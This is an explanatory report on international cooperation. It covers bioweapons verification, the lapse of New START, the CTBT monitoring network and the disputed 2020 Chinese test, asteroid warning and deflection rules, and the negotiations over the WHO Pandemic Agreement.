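Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Diplomats were surprised, because the United States had resisted discussing verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

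Fluegel urged other governments to treat the speech as a political opening rather than a technical plan. Specialists disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but none expects it to be enough by itself. It could, for example, search public information for signs of a hidden programme or help poorer countries prepare the reports that members exchange each year.

Little came of the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons and that no fact sheet followed. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) records a lunchtime event of the same name that the United States finally held in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested there that AI could flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned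 verification only in his last paragraph and did not explain how AI would help with it. In CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), Guthrie saw the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention. But by the following August the American delegation was questioning the words "legally-binding", which gives little reason to think that Washington was planning compulsory checks.

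### What the ban achieved without inspectors

Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit. Another explanation is that the military drawbacks that persuaded Nixon would have put off other governments too. But those drawbacks did not deter the Soviet Union, so they probably cannot account for all of the restraint.

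The ban also made the Soviet weapons less useful. A government that denies having a weapon can't openly threaten to use it, so it gets little deterrence from it. The Soviet Union never claimed a right to biological weapons, and no government claims one today. When Russia accused the United States and Ukraine in 2022 of running military biological programmes, it relied on the convention and took its complaint to the Security Council, where only China voted with it. Russia had very weak evidence, but it still treated the ban as a standard that governments should meet.

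Britain and the United States did not restart their own programmes after learning what the Soviet Union had done, which is some evidence that the norm mattered. However, both had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed, so they gave up little by holding back.

The convention probably reduced the number of countries that tried to build biological weapons. But it did not stop the Soviet Union, and a single large violator may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suspicions also persist because there are no inspections to settle them. In a compliance report described by The Washington Times (2025), for instance, the United States raised concerns about Chinese research with both medical and military uses.

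### What New START limited

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Weapons in storage did not count. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) puts each country's total at about 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed. The deployed figure is higher than 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

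Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. The two governments therefore exchanged detailed figures twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles or bombers, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover each warhead to hide its design.

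| Date | What stopped | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Inspections | COVID-19 |
| February 2023 | Russia's participation, including its data exchange | American support for Ukraine |
| 5 February 2026 | The limits themselves | The treaty's term ended |

New START inspections never resumed after the pandemic. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), and the United States then stopped sharing its own data.

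In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump never took up the offer. As the treaty was expiring, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits informally for at least six months. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, replied that any extension would have to be formal. The two sides did agree to restore a channel between their armed forces that had been closed since 2021.

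### Why the limits lapsed

The war in Ukraine explains the loss of inspections better than the loss of the limits, since Russia was still offering to keep the limits nearly four years after it invaded. Governments had also abandoned other arms control treaties before the war. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three, including the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles.

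Distrust made Washington less willing to keep the old terms. Trump called New START a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly violating", and Russia had indeed broken the treaty by refusing inspections. But Joe Biden had extended it in 2021 despite years of American complaints about other Russian violations, so distrust did not make an American refusal inevitable.

American officials gave the most weight to China, whose arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. The Pentagon expects the arsenal to reach 1,000 by 2030, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). This growth best explains why Trump let the limits expire even though Russia was willing to keep them.

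The fixed end date made that choice easier. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and Biden and Putin had used it. After February 2026 the limits would continue only if both governments decided to keep them, so Trump could end them by doing nothing. To leave a permanent treaty, he would have had to give notice and defend the withdrawal. That might not have stopped him, since in 2019 he left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which had no end date.

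Fear of nuclear war may also have faded. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the longer nuclear weapons go unused, the harder it is to create the alarm that drove Cold War negotiators. This is plausible but hard to test, and fear alone doesn't guarantee a deal, as the failure of 1946 shows.

### Is a two-party limit out of date?

DiNanno argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". New START did not cover China or Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons. China has built hundreds of new missile silos, and an American planner who wants to be able to hit each of them needs more warheads, whatever Russia does. In this view, the treaty restricted how the United States could respond to a threat that the treaty did not limit.

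Supporters of the limits could still think the treaty was imperfect. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that the country "did lose something" when it expired. Russia can now add warheads as freely as the United States can. Suppose China could deploy 600 warheads while the United States and Russia stayed at 1,550 each. The United States would then face 2,150 warheads with 1,550 of its own, a gap of 600. If the United States and Russia each added 500, the gap would still be 600.

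The American argument is strong for the 2030s but weak as a reason to refuse one more year. China's whole arsenal was still less than half as large as the one New START let the United States deploy. The offer had some drawbacks, because it did not restore inspections and each extra year might have made the next harder to refuse. But accepting it would have given both countries more time to negotiate and less reason to add warheads in the meantime.

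A limit for three countries is also hard to design. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, no numbers can satisfy both unless China has none. An equal limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, while a freeze at present numbers would keep it far below the others. China also has reason to wait, since it expects to bargain from greater strength later. Russia says that a wider treaty should cover Britain and France.

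### Talks about talks

According to Kommersant, there was no dialogue by August 2026, six months after the treaty expired, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ["How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"], 2026). Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, had told Russian state media in July that Washington let the limits lapse because it wanted to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In September Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

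Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of the three. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Reagan and Gorbachev had in 1985, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China still refuses to discuss three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Xi did call for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons (Gulf News, *'No winners in nuclear war'*), but that call commits China to nothing in the near term. New START still had no replacement at the end of November (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026).

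### When inspection helps an enemy aim

Rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, even though doing so could often save them money. Inspections could remove the fear of cheating, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse them because they can also reveal how to attack the inspected state. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than this limit allows, no deal is possible.

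In their model, the minimum chance of detection depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose keeping a deal is worth 10 more to a state than a breakdown. Each period, a secret weapons programme costs 1 and has a 5% chance of success, which would be worth 100 more than a breakdown. Its expected gain per period is 5 minus 1, or 4. The state loses the 10 if monitors catch it or if the programme succeeds, because success reveals the weapon. Ignoring discounting, cheating doesn't pay if monitors have at least a 37% chance per period of detecting an unfinished programme.

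If better technology doubles the chance of success to 10%, the monitors need to detect 89% of such programmes. If success is worth only 20, the original programme has no expected gain, so the deal needs no monitoring. If any inspections good enough to detect more than half of all programmes would also show the other side where to strike, the original deal would still work, but the deal with the better technology would not.

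Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. In the 1990s, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers still managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

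Governments agreed to ban biological weapons without inspections, which at first seems to fit the theory badly. The most likely explanation is that American officials thought the temptation to cheat was low, as in the example where success is worth only 20. The Soviet Union valued the weapons far more highly, so the agreed level of monitoring was much too low to deter it from cheating.

Inspectors would struggle to provide the minimum monitoring that a ban on biological weapons needs. Work on medicines can hide work on weapons, and a ban needs closer monitoring than a high numerical limit because a state's first weapons change the balance of power more than a few added to a large arsenal. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to control military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. The American objections of 2001 concerned trade secrets as well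 as defence, so states may accept less monitoring of biology than a purely military theory suggests. AI that searches public information could help because it needs no access to laboratories, but a system that relied on their private data would raise the same objections.

New START was easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention. Missiles are large, the inspections covered known bases, and covers on the warheads hid their design from inspectors. A few dozen extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between such large arsenals, which helps explain why the limits lasted three years without inspections or data exchange.

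The war made inspections a greater security risk for Russia. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck Russian air bases that housed nuclear bombers. Putin mentioned such attacks when he suspended the treaty, and claimed that Western experts had helped with the drones. He may also have wanted to put pressure on Washington, but Coe and Vaynman's argument makes his refusal of inspections easier to understand. Their argument doesn't explain why the limits ended, since Russia offered to keep them and the United States no longer wanted a deal without China.

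China would probably find inspections more dangerous than Russia did. It has fewer weapons, so it depends more on an enemy not knowing exactly where they are. Satellites can photograph its new silos but can't reliably show which ones contain missiles, and inspections that revealed this would also give American planners their targets. Coe and Vaynman's account suggests starting with something each side can count from outside, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launchers in 1972. China might find a limit on silos safer, but such a limit would leave out the warheads that Washington most wants to count.

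## Shared detection networks for nuclear tests and asteroids

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, so governments can look for one without sending inspectors into each other's military bases. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and provides for a worldwide network of sensors to detect violations. The treaty is still not in force, but the network has run for more than twenty years. Astronomers and space agencies similarly share warnings about asteroids, without a treaty.

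### Four kinds of sensor

The network, called the International Monitoring System, will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. The CTBTO, which runs it from Vienna, had approved 293 stations and 14 laboratories by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Method | What it picks up | Stations planned | Stations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
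| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

The first three methods can show that something exploded and roughly where. Only radioactive traces can show that the explosion was nuclear, and an underground test may leak too little gas for any station to detect.

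Stations send their readings to Vienna almost immediately. Software and analysts there turn them into lists of events, and member states can get the lists and the raw data. Under the treaty, governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test, so a country that distrusts its rivals' conclusions can have its own scientists check the readings.

The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, in October 2006, even though its yield was less than a kiloton and the network was only partly built. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. For the 2013 test, member states received a first estimate of the time and place in little more than an hour, before North Korea had announced it. But North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests, so these successes are weak evidence that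 the network would detect a test that a country was trying to hide.

### Nine missing ratifications

The test ban treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification brought the total to 179 in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44. Any one of the 44 can hold up the treaty indefinitely, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the substances it controls.

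The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify Russian and Chinese compliance. The network exists anyway because in November 1996 the signatories set up a commission to prepare for the treaty to take effect, whose tasks include running the stations provisionally (CTBTO (2025)).

That commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, so for now it can only practise. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, Kommersant reported.

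### What happened on 22 June 2020?

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban. China denied the accusation and called it a pretext for new American tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

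Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied within hours that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). A Chinese ambassador soon cited this reply in his country's defence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). On 17 February the State Department added that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Floyd (2026) then confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were too weak for anyone to assess their cause with confidence, so his first statement had given China a stronger defence than the data could support.

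The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A country can hide a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which weakens the shock to the surrounding rock. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, gives the American estimate for the 2020 event as 10 tonnes if there was no cavity. A cavity in hard rock can weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield could have been 200–400 tonnes. The largest recorded reduction, by a factor of 70, was in salt, but China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock.

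SWP takes the accusation seriously, partly because the second tremor could have been the cavity collapsing. However, the two positions that Floyd gave are nearly 60 km apart, so SWP's explanation requires large location errors, which are quite possible with such faint signals. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, said that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion but that a natural event was still possible, because the signal was weak and came from a single station (Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). Satellite images of the site were inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. American intelligence has also been wrong before, as in 1997, when the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test, according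 to PISM (2026), a Polish institute.

The public evidence doesn't show whether China tested a weapon. An inspection soon after the event might have answered the question, but neither China nor the United States, which made the accusation, has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would allow such inspections.

The network is even less likely to detect smaller explosions, and experts cited in The Independent's *US official defends Trump's nuclear test comments by citing mounting risks* say it can't detect very low-yield tests inside underground metal chambers. Such tests would still break the ban. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, summarised by Liang, found that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could improve more advanced designs. The network is more sensitive at old test sites, where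 scientists can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. On 30 September 2026 the United States blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled test looks like (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

### Who gets told about an asteroid

The CTBTO's infrasound stations also recorded the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. No telescope had detected it beforehand. Later that year the UN General Assembly endorsed two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network links the observatories and institutes that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies, including those of the United States, Europe, China, Russia and Japan, to work out how to deflect an asteroid. Both groups can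 advise governments but not order them to act.

The groups agreed in advance on when to act:

| Action | Size of asteroid | Chance of impact | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Over 10 metres | Over 1% | Any |
| Advise threatened countries to prepare | Over 20 metres | Over 10% | Within 20 years |
| Start planning possible missions | Over 50 metres | Over 1% | Within 50 years |

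Fixed thresholds make it harder for a government or agency to withhold bad news. They also guarantee false alarms, since about 99 in 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss.

### Two months with 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after it passed closest to Earth. Astronomers estimated that it was 40–90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. After the estimated chance of impact passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a notice on 29 January 2025, which the UN's space office passed on to governments. NASA and the European Space Agency each calculated the odds and published them as they changed.

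NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, then fell to a few thousandths of a percent within a week. It is normal for an estimate to rise and then fall sharply as measurements improve. Suppose an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line 1.28 million km long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,800 km wide, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 430,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next measurements leave Earth off the line, the chance drops almost to zero.

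The space agencies discussed the asteroid in Vienna in early February. They agreed to keep watching it and did not recommend a mission, which was sensible because the estimates were changing quickly. Observatories in several countries then supplied the measurements that ruled out an impact with Earth. Later observations with the James Webb Space Telescope put the asteroid's width at about 60 metres and eventually ruled out a collision with the Moon.

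The decision would have been much harder if the chance of impact had stayed at 3%. The asteroid was moving out of range of ground telescopes until 2028. Governments could have paid for a mission against an object that would probably miss, or waited for certainty and had four years left. A government that looked only four years ahead would have had good reason to wait, but DART, the NASA spacecraft that hit a harmless asteroid in 2022 and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, took five years from approval of its early design to impact.

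### Why governments keep paying

Low cost partly explains why such networks last. The CTBTO's budget was $139.3 million in both 2025 and 2026, about a fifth of the $700 million that DiNanno gives as the price of one new American bomber. Unlike Intelsat, the satellite network that governments once owned together, it earns its members no revenue, but their contributions are too small to concern most finance ministries. Low cost alone does not keep a scheme going, though, since New START's inspections stopped even though they cost very little compared with the weapons they covered.

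Many members also use the data for their own purposes. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had agreements to use the network's readings for tsunami warnings. The main attraction for the United States is access to other countries' territory. According to The Washington Times (2007), American officials pointed out that the organisation could put sensors in countries such as Iran and China, where the United States could not. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, just after revoking its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna.

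These uses give countries a reason to want the network but less reason to pay for it, because they can get much of the benefit without paying. By the end of 2025, only 104 of the 187 members had paid that year's dues in full.

The great powers seem to tolerate the network mainly because it does not limit anyone's weapons. A seismometer in Kazakhstan also does not show an enemy where missiles are, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman see in inspections. China's arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020 without any test the network could identify. The few known failures of cooperation also fit this explanation, because they came when the data might have embarrassed the host. After a Russian missile test went wrong in 2019 and released radiation, nearby Russian stations stopped reporting. Russian officials said that sending data was voluntary and that the accident had nothing to do with the test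 ban. The State Department complained in 2020 that China often blocked data from its stations.

The network does help to restrain nuclear testing. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Self-interest accounts for some of this decline. SWP argues that China would learn far more than the United States if both resumed testing, because the United States has carried out 1,054 tests and China 45.

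### The case against American funding

DiNanno made the sovereigntist argument in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, a report he wrote for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, before taking up his present post. He objected that Americans were paying $29 million a year towards a treaty their Senate had rejected, while also paying to run their own stations and subsidising other countries'. He also argued that Russia and China withheld data without consequences, and that fewer tests had not stopped rivals from building more weapons. He wanted clear conditions on American money and a fairer split of the cost of the American stations.

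The complaint about paying twice is reasonable, as is the demand that hosts keep their stations running. But the public case for the February 2026 accusation rested on a reading from a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, so the network gave the United States evidence it could share without revealing its own intelligence. Sovereigntist politics also does not always lead to cuts. Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request* notes that Trump's first administration asked Congress for $31 million for the organisation in its 2018 budget.

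### Late payments and ageing stations

The CTBTO collected about 84% of its dues in 2025, down from about 94% in 2024, which left it roughly $22 million short. China and Russia had paid in full by the end of 2025, but the United States had paid only part (CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025)). By 23 August 2026, China and Russia had paid part of their 2026 dues, and the United States was not listed as having paid anything (CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026)). Some governments pay late in the year, so the final 2026 figures may be higher.

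The 2026 budget was frozen at the previous year's level, a cut after inflation. The European Union has expressed concern about the freeze and urged countries to pay their arrears, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*. Many stations are wearing out, and members let the organisation keep a one-time $12.4 million from an earlier surplus, most of it for upkeep. Host countries must maintain the 120 auxiliary seismic stations themselves, and some poorer ones can't afford to, so donors such as the EU and Kazakhstan help.

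Asteroid warning depends even more on one country, the United States. NASA-funded surveys have found more than 90% of the known near-Earth asteroids, and NASA also pays for the centre in Massachusetts that collects the world's observations. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by almost half, though it kept money for a new space telescope to find asteroids. Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026, but other countries had no vote on a decision that could have weakened their protection.

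### Who may push an asteroid?

No agreement settles who may deflect an asteroid, who must, or who pays if the attempt goes wrong. A spacecraft that hits an asteroid too gently may only move the point of impact, so a mission to save one country could put another in danger. A 1972 convention makes a country liable for damage that its spacecraft cause on Earth, but lawyers disagree about whether that includes damage from an asteroid the country has pushed. A country that could help but is not under threat therefore has a reason not to get involved.

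A nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a large asteroid at short notice. A 1963 treaty that binds the United States and Russia forbids nuclear explosions in space, and the CTBT would forbid them everywhere. Governments could make an exception in an emergency, but rivals might suspect that planetary defence was a cover for putting weapons in space.

Nobody knows where the next dangerous asteroid will strike, so governments that agreed on rules now would have unusually little idea which countries those rules would help. They lose that advantage once astronomers publish a path of possible impact points. For asteroid 2024 YR4, the path ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. India was the only major space power clearly on that path, so if the risk had grown, most of the threatened countries would have had to ask others to act for them,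 with no agreed rule to appeal to.

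## The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Countries without vaccine factories also had no agreed rule to appeal to when COVID-19 spread in 2020. By that April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories banning or restricting exports of masks, medicines and other goods. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to make the next response fairer and faster. The agreement is not in force because members have yet to agree on the annex that contains its main bargain.

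### Who got vaccines in 2021

Rich countries ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated that by mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people. These orders helped everyone to some extent, because they paid for factories before the trials had finished, but they also gave the buyers earlier access to the doses.

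COVAX, a scheme run by the WHO and two vaccine funds, was supposed to buy doses for the world and share them out by population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion by the end of 2021, but it had delivered about 240 million by early September and reached 1 billion only in mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion, but many of them had arrived after the worst waves. At the end of 2021, roughly one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in high-income countries.

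COVAX had too little money early on and relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. The Indian government stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021, as infections surged at home, and deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November. The European Union exported many doses but began requiring licences for exports in January 2021, and Italy used the rule in March to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The United States exported almost none of its early output. Commentators called these policies vaccine nationalism, although most governments, whatever their ideology, would probably have done the same with frightened voters and too few doses.

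### Samples in return for vaccines

Vaccine makers need pathogen samples or genetic sequences from poorer countries, because new diseases often appear in places with few vaccine factories. Laboratories can send a sequence around the world as a text file. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days.

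Indonesia used this leverage in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In 2011 WHO members agreed on an influenza framework under which manufacturers sign contracts promising the WHO a share of their vaccines in a flu pandemic. The contracts are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since.

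The Pandemic Agreement would extend the idea to other diseases. Article 12, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), puts the rapid sharing of samples and sequences "on an equal footing" with the sharing of benefits. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to offer the WHO 20% of its vaccines, medicines and tests for the disease as they were produced. It would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to need. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes a fixed share of production as one of developing countries' key requests.

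Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If every manufacturer had taken part, the 20% share would have been about 2.2 billion doses, slightly more than COVAX's target.

Each side has reason to fear moving first. A country that publishes a sequence can't take it back. Paramoer (2026), in *Africa should protect the value of its pathogen data*, points out that South Africa got travel bans and too few vaccines after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021. Sequence data from an Ebola patient in Guinea helped an American company, Regeneron, develop a profitable treatment, and Guinea received none of the revenue. Countries with vaccine factories would be promising doses before they knew whether their own people would have enough, or whether the next country with an outbreak would report it promptly.

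Contracts with manufacturers solve only part of this commitment problem. The Indian government, rather than the Serum Institute, stopped vaccine exports in 2021, and a contract between the company and the WHO would not have bound the government. The annex is supposed to make exports easier, but the agreement itself only has governments "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate and temporary. Factories in more countries would make the world less dependent on any one government. The agreement commits its parties to support such factories, but they will take years to build.

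### The clause on lockdowns

Opponents in several countries warned that the agreement would let the WHO impose lockdowns and vaccine mandates. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to withdraw his support for it. The fear had some basis, because in 2022 some governments had proposed amending the International Health Regulations, an older set of binding rules on outbreaks, to commit countries to following WHO recommendations in an emergency. Negotiators dropped those proposals. Gript, an Irish news outlet, credits criticism from member states and legal observers with removing contested provisions from later drafts.

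Article 22 of the Pandemic Agreement denies the WHO "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. It specifically rules out orders on travel bans, vaccine mandates and lockdowns. Other articles protect national control. Amendments bind only the parties that accept them, except that amendments to technical annexes bind any party that does not object within six months. A party can give notice of withdrawal after two years and leave a year later.

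The clause fully answers the charge about lockdowns, but not the objections of sovereigntists who oppose giving away scarce medicines or who think that even WHO advice puts too much pressure on elected governments. Slovakia, whose government opposed the agreement, asked for a committee vote, which went 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The United States was absent, according to WSWS's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025), an article on a socialist site that criticizes the text for binding governments too little. Two months later the Trump administration, citing sovereignty, also rejected the revised health regulations, although these too leave WHO recommendations non-binding.

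Developing countries also appeal to sovereignty, arguing that they own the biological resources on their territory, a principle the agreement accepts. But this argument leads them to want stricter international rules, because a right to their pathogens is worth little if foreign companies can use the data without paying.

### Who must sign, and when?

Governments cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, has adopted the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. This condition stops governments from bringing the disease surveillance duties into force before the benefits, but it also delays the rest of the agreement. Cullinan (2026) reported in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* that Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, complained that the annex was keeping the whole agreement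 "hostage". The resolution that adopted the agreement asks countries to follow it voluntarily if a pandemic comes first (WHO, 2025).

The main dispute pits the EU and other rich countries against the African countries and the 33-member Group for Equity. The Group for Equity includes China and Brazil, as well as India, whose export ban badly damaged COVAX.

| | African countries' "federated" model | EU's "hybrid" model |
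|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data | National and regional bodies | Existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
| When users take on obligations | Before they get access | At different stages, depending on the type of access |
| Main fear | Companies will take the data and give nothing back | Strict rules will slow research and drive users elsewhere |

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) explains that both models include binding contracts. The EU objects to imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research because it thinks this would burden small companies and encourage scientists to avoid the system. A legal brief described in AIDS Healthcare Foundation's *Legal Experts Warn Proposed Pandemic Deal Undermines Equity* criticizes two routes in the hybrid model: a "green" route that gives users access with no duty to share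 benefits, and an "orange" route that gives them access if they promise to sign a contract later, on terms not yet settled.

The dispute is sharper because some rich countries want scientists to be able to download sequences anonymously, as they can from many public databases today. But the WHO could hardly enforce a contract against a company without knowing that the company had used the data.

Suppose a manufacturer can make 100 million doses a month for a year and sell them at $20 each. Under a WHO contract, it donates 10 million a month and sells another 10 million at $5, so its monthly revenue falls from $2 billion to $1.65 billion. If it could get the pathogen data only by signing, it would sign. If it could get the data elsewhere after a delay, it would sign only if the delay would cost it more than about two months of sales, ignoring production costs. If it could get the data anonymously,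 it would face no delay, so only goodwill or government pressure would persuade it to sign.

Pakistan's delegate rejected the argument that companies will find the data anyway, saying that availability somewhere is not the same as lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This distinction may matter to a large company that fears lawsuits, but less to one that expects nobody to find out. Anonymity also worries some scientists on safety grounds. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* describes a February 2026 letter warning WHO members that weak safeguards could let people misuse data on dangerous viruses.

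Requiring scientists to register for access seems reasonable, since it would take them minutes. The EU has a better case against making a university laboratory accept the same duties as a vaccine company. A compromise might let researchers start work as soon as they registered, provided they had accepted fixed terms that would apply to any product they developed. The "orange" route leaves those terms open, so a company would negotiate them when it already had a vaccine and the WHO badly needed doses.

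### From May 2026 to May 2027

The annex was due at the Assembly of May 2026, but members still disagreed about payments, licences for other manufacturers and how much to reserve in emergencies short of a pandemic, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. On 22 May the Assembly gave negotiators another year and told them to develop legally binding contracts between users and the WHO. Buder thinks this instruction leaves less room to rely on voluntary promises.

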